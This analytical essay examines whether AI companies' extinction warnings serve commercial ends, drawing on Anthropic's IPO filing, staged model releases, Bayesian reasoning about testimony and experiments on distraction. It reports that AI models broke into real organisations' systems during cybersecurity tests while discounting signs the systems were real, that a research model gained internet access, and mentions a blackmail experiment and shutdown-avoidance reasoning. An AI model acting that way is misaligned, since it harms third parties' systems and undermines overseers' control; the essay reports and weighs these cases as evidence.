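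Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who worries about extinction, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the same document plays down the danger. He notes that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. He also thinks the company understated how much it would spend on safety. In his reading, the business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

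His reading better explains why the filing gives extinction only a few sentences among tens of thousands of words, most of them about threats to Anthropic's profits. If Anthropic's lawyers had thought that fear of extinction would help sell the shares, they would probably have made more of it. Chakravorti (2026) makes a related complaint in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors.

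The risks didn't keep investors away. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November, the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). The warnings may have helped the sale, or buyers may have ignored them and looked at the revenue.

Anthropic has also lost business over its principles. It refused to let the American military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Nolan reports that the prospectus warned that the company's reputation could suffer lasting harm and that customers might buy less. The dispute also brought good publicity in the short term, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's list of free apps within days, but the company could not have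 counted on that when it refused.

### Models held back

OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version, saying that people might use the model to produce false news, spam and disinformation. It released a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. It said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" by then.

Many researchers had called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI got far more attention by withholding the model than it could have expected from offering it as a free download, and it set up a profit-making arm the following month. Two graduate students reproduced the full model by August, so the delay gave the world little protection. OpenAI's defenders replied that nobody could have known in February how people would use the model, and that releasing it in stages was a practical way to find out. This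 is a fair defence of staged release, but the forecast of harm was wrong about GPT-2. It was right about later models, which propagandists were using by 2024, though OpenAI found that their campaigns attracted little attention.

Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. It gave the model only to selected organisations, many of them responsible for widely used software, so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. By November it was selling the same underlying model in two forms, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Fable, which has strong safeguards, is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

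Of the four commercial explanations, the one about advertising a model's power to customers fits this case best, because Anthropic was giving the model to the kind of large organisation that might later pay for it. But Anthropic also gave up months of sales to everyone else. The American government's restrictions in June, which lasted almost three weeks, were a further cost. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, described the government's power to impose such restrictions as a threat to the share sale.

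### Break-ins and a training pause

Events in the summer of 2026 tested the warning about hacking. Mills reports from the prospectus that four of Anthropic's models got into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's agents did something similar, and so did models from Meta and Google, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

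The incidents show that AI models can break into real systems, a claim some critics had dismissed as exaggeration when Anthropic announced Mythos. They also show that this ability isn't unique to Anthropic, which makes it a weaker reason to buy Anthropic's model. Meta had such incidents too, although its leaders had spent years dismissing the danger and nobody there stood to gain from an embarrassing break-in that seemed to prove its rivals right.

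These incidents are much weaker evidence for warnings about extinction. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic said that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but someone had wrongly connected the test to the internet. The models discounted signs that the systems were real and carried on recklessly, which Anthropic judged to be misaligned behaviour. But it found no sign that they were pursuing their own goals or trying to hide what they were doing. Someone who expects AI to seek power can see the recklessness as an early form of that problem, while a sceptic can attribute it to a badly configured test.

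Anthropic had reasons other than honesty to publish the incidents. The victims might have revealed them, and a company about to sell shares has to disclose such incidents. Still, disclosure exposed the company to lawsuits and stricter rules, and it made customers wonder what the models might do on the customers' own computers.

OpenAI went further that autumn and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. When training resumed, the models had no live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause in some training in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026).

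The autumn pause is better evidence of concern than any letter, because leaving expensive computers idle costs money and gives rivals time to catch up. It also disproves the claim that no company in a race can stop alone. But it lasted 11 days, about a sixteenth of the time the 2023 letter asked for, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to continue. A company unconcerned about extinction would also stop work after losing control of a valuable model, just as a factory stops a machine after an accident. The pause shows that OpenAI takes this kind of failure seriously, but not that it would accept a long delay.

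### Which commercial predictions hold

| How the warning is supposed to help | What fits | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| It advertises AI's power to customers | The limited release of Mythos | Anthropic's request for binding tests, and the sales it lost |
| It justifies investment | OpenAI and Anthropic warned more than richer companies did | Altman played down the danger while raising record sums |
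| It brings rules that favour large companies | Altman's call for licences in 2023 | OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, and most campaign money went to opponents of strict rules |
| It draws attention away from present harms | OpenAI lobbied for a lighter European AI Act while its leaders warned of extinction | Meta had much to gain from a distraction but hardly warned |

The prediction about customers holds only for cybersecurity. The prediction about investment is roughly right about which companies warn, but the timing doesn't consistently fit. Amodei published his most hopeful essay in October 2024, when Anthropic needed large investments. In September 2026, weeks before the prospectus appeared, he warned that AI might be able to take over the internet within a year. The second case alone would suggest that warnings are timed to the share sale.

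The prediction about regulation fits the evidence worst, since Anthropic is the only large company that has regularly supported new safety laws. The prediction about distraction also fits poorly. Meta faced public anger in 2025 after reporters found that its rules let chatbots have inappropriate conversations with young children, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. Meta's leaders didn't tell a frightening story about superintelligence that year, though it would have been a convenient distraction.

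None of the four explanations accounts for the professors who signed the extinction statement or for Kokotajlo's refusal to sign away his right to criticise OpenAI. They better explain which warnings companies are willing to make sacrifices for. Companies have endorsed general statements, released models in stages and stopped work for days at a time. No leading American developer has accepted a long unilateral pause, and the leaders of these companies did not sign the one statement that called for a ban on superintelligence for everyone.

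## Whether the source of a warning counts against it

Commercial motives may explain some of the warnings that companies give, and belief in a coming superintelligence may explain others. Even when critics are right about where a warning came from, whether people should take it less seriously depends largely on whether they can check its claims.

### The genetic fallacy

The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of treating a claim as false because of where it came from. Philosophers of science began using the name in the 1920s or 1930s for confusing how someone arrived at a theory with the evidence for it. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows she would otherwise lose her seat. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. If she had lost campaign donations over it, we might admire her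 courage, but that wouldn't make the position right either. Similarly, Kokotajlo's willingness to lose $1.7 million doesn't show that he is right about AI.

Reasoning from a belief's origins is sometimes sound. If a woman with good eyesight sees a cat on a mat a few feet away in daylight, the way she formed her belief is an excellent reason to think the cat is there. It is much harder to show from a belief's origins that it is false. Suppose a man got his belief from a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers. He has no good reason for his belief, but the toy is right about half the time. To conclude that he is wrong, we would need to know that his source is wrong more often than right. Klement calls such sources "anti-reliable" and thinks they are rare.

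If fear of superintelligence came from science fiction, that removes a reason to believe in the danger but gives no reason to believe AI is safe. Critics have a stronger argument when they point to a record of failed predictions, as Ioan Marc Jones does with decades of them from technology executives. But those executives mostly predicted wonders, so their record is at least as much a reason to doubt AI's promised benefits as to doubt its dangers.

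Critics can also fairly ask where a belief came from when a warning relies on who holds it. Klement describes a man who is sure that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens but can't remember why. He reasons that he probably heard it from a reliable source, so it is probably true. Coxon invited similar reasoning by writing in a post that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone. The obvious explanation is that they have seen evidence of danger. A critic can fairly reply that ideology or money explains their belief equally well, but that reply doesn't address the boat or the blackmail experiment.

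### When listeners can't check the argument

A known liar's testimony deserves little credit, but his dishonesty doesn't affect whether his arguments are valid, as Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* explains. Most warnings about AI contain both arguments and testimony. Anyone can examine the argument that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. But when an Anthropic employee describes an unreleased model, outsiders have to take the employee's word for it.

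In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how someone who can't judge a technical dispute can reasonably choose between rival experts. He imagines sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while a man nearby describes the passing traffic. It is reasonable to believe the man until Goldman opens his eyes and sees that the man is wearing a blindfold. The description may still be accurate, but the man's word is no longer a reason to believe it.

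A motive can weaken testimony in a similar way. If two experts contradict each other and only one has something to gain, a listener who knows nothing else about them should trust the other one more. Goldman mentions expert witnesses whom defendants hire regularly and whose future work depends on how they perform in the current trial. Such interests can distort even sincere opinions, so proving that Hubinger means what he says doesn't prove that he is unbiased.

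People may also give motives too much weight. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious bias can make a personal attack effective even on people who recognise that it is irrelevant. A reader who knows that Anthropic was about to sell shares may find its arguments less convincing even after checking every step.

### How far a warning should move a listener

Traditional accounts of what makes a good argument ignore the reliability of its source, according to Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*. They prefer an approach based on Bayes' rule, which shows how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim. If *H* means that the danger is high and *W* is a warning, the rule is

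P(*H* | *W*) = P(*W* | *H*) × P(*H*) / [P(*W* | *H*) × P(*H*) + P(*W* | not *H*) × P(not *H*)]

where the vertical bar means "given".

In this example with invented numbers, a listener starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that the danger is high. An AI company would have an 80% chance of warning the public if the danger were high and a 60% chance if it were not. In 1,000 cases, the danger is high in 200, and the company warns in 160 of them. It also warns in 480 of the other 800. The danger is therefore high in 160 of the 640 cases with a warning, so a warning raises the listener's estimate from 20% to 25%.

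Now suppose an insider would resign in protest with probability 0.1 if the danger were high and 0.02 if it were not. That produces 20 resignations in the 200 dangerous cases and 16 in the other 800, so the danger is high in 20 of the 36 cases where an insider resigns, or about 56%.

| What the listener learns | Probability if the danger is high | Probability if it is not | New estimate that the danger is high |
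|---|---|---|---|
| The company warns | 0.8 | 0.6 | 25% |
| The company doesn't warn | 0.2 | 0.4 | 11% |
| The insider resigns | 0.1 | 0.02 | 56% |
| The insider stays | 0.9 | 0.98 | 19% |

The company's warning is weak evidence of danger because the company would probably have given it even if the danger were low. The insider would rarely resign in either case, but would be five times as likely to do so if the danger were high. A commercial motive matters because it makes false alarms more likely. If the company had nothing to gain and would give a false alarm with probability 0.1 instead of 0.6, its warning would raise the estimate to 67%. A cynic who thinks the company would warn with probability 0.8 whatever the danger has reason to ignore the warning, which leaves the estimate at 20%. The estimate would fall only if the company were more likely to warn when the danger was low.

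The 56% estimate is too high for most resignations that reach the news, because journalists report on the person who left and not on those who stayed. Suppose there are 50 such insiders, each deciding independently. The probability that at least one would resign is about 99% if the danger is high and 64% if it is not. Hearing only that somebody resigned should therefore move the listener's estimate to 28%. If the listener also learns that the other 49 stayed, the estimate should drop to about 2%, since we would expect five resignations if the danger were high and one if it were not.

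These figures show that we need to know how many of Coxon's colleagues had similar information and stayed. We can't use them to decide what to think about Coxon, because real colleagues influence each other and some stay because they hope to make AI safer. The rule also can't settle a quarrel about motives, since someone who distrusts Anthropic will choose different probabilities from someone who admires it. But to use the rule, both have to say how often they think the company would raise a false alarm.

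### When many experts agree

Most string theorists believe in string theory, which isn't surprising, since people who doubted it would seldom have chosen to study it. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an online essay, applies this point to transformative AI. It also gives the example of philosophers of religion. In a survey of philosophers, 70% of them accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with 16% of all respondents. Studying religion may have persuaded some of them, but a survey taken at one time can't show how many believed before they began.

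Agreement among AI safety researchers that AI is dangerous can reflect a *selection effect*, in which people who already hold a belief are more likely to join the group being studied. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 computer science students think AI could cause human extinction. If 30% of those students go into AI safety, and only 1% of the others do, the field gains 30 people who hold that belief and 9 who don't. About 77% of its new members then hold the belief, although only 10% of the students did. The proportion would be the same whether or not the 100 were right.

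The students in this example can all be rational and still reach different conclusions, because they happen to come across different evidence. Those who see a danger then have more reason to work on it. One commenter on the essay objected that perfectly rational people who knew each other's opinions would end up agreeing. The reply was that they would have to share every belief faster than they formed new ones, which no real group of researchers can do.

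People who entered a field for other reasons and then changed their minds are less subject to this effect. Hinton and Bengio worked on neural networks long before they came to fear them. But their change of mind attracted attention partly because it was unusual, and LeCun did not change his.

Agreement is also weak evidence when people get their opinions from each other. Suppose a listener starts at 20% and hears a warning from an expert who is twice as likely to give it if the danger is high. The estimate rises to 33%. A second expert who is equally reliable and has investigated independently would raise it to 50%. But if the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, it should stay at 33%. Goldman proved the general rule, that a second believer adds something only if

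P(second believes | first believes, claim true) > P(second believes | first believes, claim false)

The second expert can satisfy this condition without starting from scratch. Someone who studies a colleague's reasons, looks for objections the colleague missed and finds that those objections fail has added evidence. Having read Bostrom doesn't make Bengio's opinion worthless, but how much it adds depends on whether Bengio would have noticed if Bostrom was wrong.

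AI systems' estimates of the danger from AI are a recent example of agreement that adds little evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the systems consistently put the danger at about 10% when asked. They referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, so their answer is probably not an independent judgement. More expensive models gave higher figures, which might reflect information that better models have about their own abilities, but the study doesn't establish that.

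The staff of AI companies are also self-selected. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype has little reason to join, and someone who thinks building it will kill everyone may refuse to. Employees who become very worried may leave. We should therefore expect the remaining staff to believe in AI's power and to think building it is acceptable, whether or not either belief is true.

Professional sceptics are selected in a similar way, since people who are impressed by AI seldom write books about AI hype. A critic known for doubting AI may lose readers and invitations if she changes her mind, and people then stop counting her as a sceptic. Goldman also warns that a research community may exaggerate its evidence to win money and recognition. That could happen among safety researchers who depend on donors worried about extinction, and equally among researchers who study AI's present harms and need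 funders to care about those instead.

Superforecasters and others who weren't chosen for their views on AI are less affected by this selection. But they usually know less about AI than specialists do, so a listener often has to choose between expertise and independence.

### Reassurance from people with something to sell

Motives can distort reassurance as well as warnings. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap may exist because companies funded research on drugs they already expected to do well. Even so, a favourable report should reassure a patient much less if a drug company paid for it than if a non-profit did.

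The same discount applies to people who say that AI is safe. Andreessen invests in AI, Huang sells the chips it runs on, and a ban on powerful systems would hurt both. Suppose an executive like them would reassure the public with probability 0.9 if the danger were low and 0.7 if it were high. A listener who initially put the chance of high danger at 20% should then lower it only to about 16%. People who dismiss Amodei's warnings because he sells AI should give Andreessen's confidence no more weight, unless they can show that he has less to gain from what he says.

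### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Some critics object to what warnings do, whatever the motive behind them. Kayser-Bril's claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is the best-known objection of this kind. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed it from articles and blog posts as an argument with two premises:

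1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helps companies turn public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues test the premises. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk. Readers can check the paper's reasoning for themselves, so his job is a reason to look carefully at its choice of examples but not to reject its conclusions.)

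Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, as talk of extinction spread. Swoboda and colleagues find "no evidence" that the talk caused the increase. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the money and that faster development then made people worry. More investment could also help to fix present problems. Their explanation is plausible, but they don't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of ChatGPT, so we still don't know whether the warnings increased funding.

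AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but so are academics, politicians and campaigners. The tobacco and energy industries also had great influence on policy, without warning of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that executives owe their prominence to money and power. They accept that executives who promote self-regulation could distract from present harms, but say this is common in profitable industries and doesn't depend on talk of extinction.

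Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. They cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. This is weak evidence, because a company has to respond to a scandal whatever it would rather discuss. Their better point is that frightening people would be a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened people tend to want more of it.

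In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI had also covered bias, fraud and job losses. So politicians did not forget about present harms. But the veto supports Swoboda and colleagues' argument less than they suggest, because California's legislature had already spent time on SB 1047 and passed it.

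Attention to one danger need not distract from another. Google searches for AI ethics and funding for AI ethics organisations grew or held steady while talk of extinction increased, though they might have grown faster without that talk. Swoboda and colleagues also concede some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased material from training data might do a lot to reduce discrimination but nothing to prevent a loss of control.

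They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. That is fair for the version they reconstructed, but its first premise claims four effects at once, which makes it easier to reject than it needs to be. Kayser-Bril would need only one of them. He could drop the claim about investment and still argue that warnings helped weaken European law.

### Experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individual readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

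Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its present harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would see different content in a similar style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effects of the headlines about existential risk.

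| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The asterisks mark results that fail the usual test for ruling out chance, whether clearly or narrowly, after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The only sign of distraction is a 0.42 drop in how serious people thought present harms would be. It came very close to passing the test, but the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. In that experiment, people also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

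This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make readers stop caring about discrimination or false information. It doesn't show what happens after years of such headlines. Participants could also rate every issue as important, whereas a newspaper has limited space on its front page and a parliament has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, regulators' attention and political agendas. Kayser-Bril's argument is about politicians, so these experiments hardly test it.

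### Do warnings make AI look more capable or attract investment?

Hoes and Gilardi's results give the sales-pitch argument some support, because warnings made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. But they asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, which mixes ability with likelihood, and most customers don't pay for the ability to do harm. In May they also asked how powerful people thought AI was, which is closer to Serazio's claim, but they don't report the answers in the main text of their article.

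*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing belief in useful abilities, though it mainly studied whether humanlike descriptions of AI change people's opinions. To check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind, the researchers gave 97 Americans excerpts from articles about catastrophic dangers, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards the participants thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing.

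Readers' combined answers about whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed. The data were about seven times as likely if the reading had no effect as if it had one (the same kind of ratio was five to one for the insider's resignation). This counts against the idea that warnings make AI seem better at its job. However, the combined measure covered both whether AI would match doctors and teachers and whether people would prefer it to them, so readers could have become more impressed by AI but less willing to use it, and the two changes would have cancelled out. The results for ability alone were inconclusive, and the test had no comparison group.

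Neither experiment measured investment, and nobody seems to have tested whether warnings increase it, though opinions are easier to find. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the idea of an existential threat, if anything, helped AI companies, because governments and businesses would have to spend money on AI to defend themselves. He also called such attention "what you want" before a share sale. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said investors didn't ask whether a company would end civilisation. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some feared the warnings would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic, which would dilute their shares.

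In a proper test, researchers could show investors the same description of a company with and without a warning about extinction, and ask how much they would invest. Researchers can also now study how Anthropic's share price moves when its employees speak out. They would have to separate the effect of a warning from the effect of whatever prompted it, since customers may want to buy the same new model that frightens its makers.
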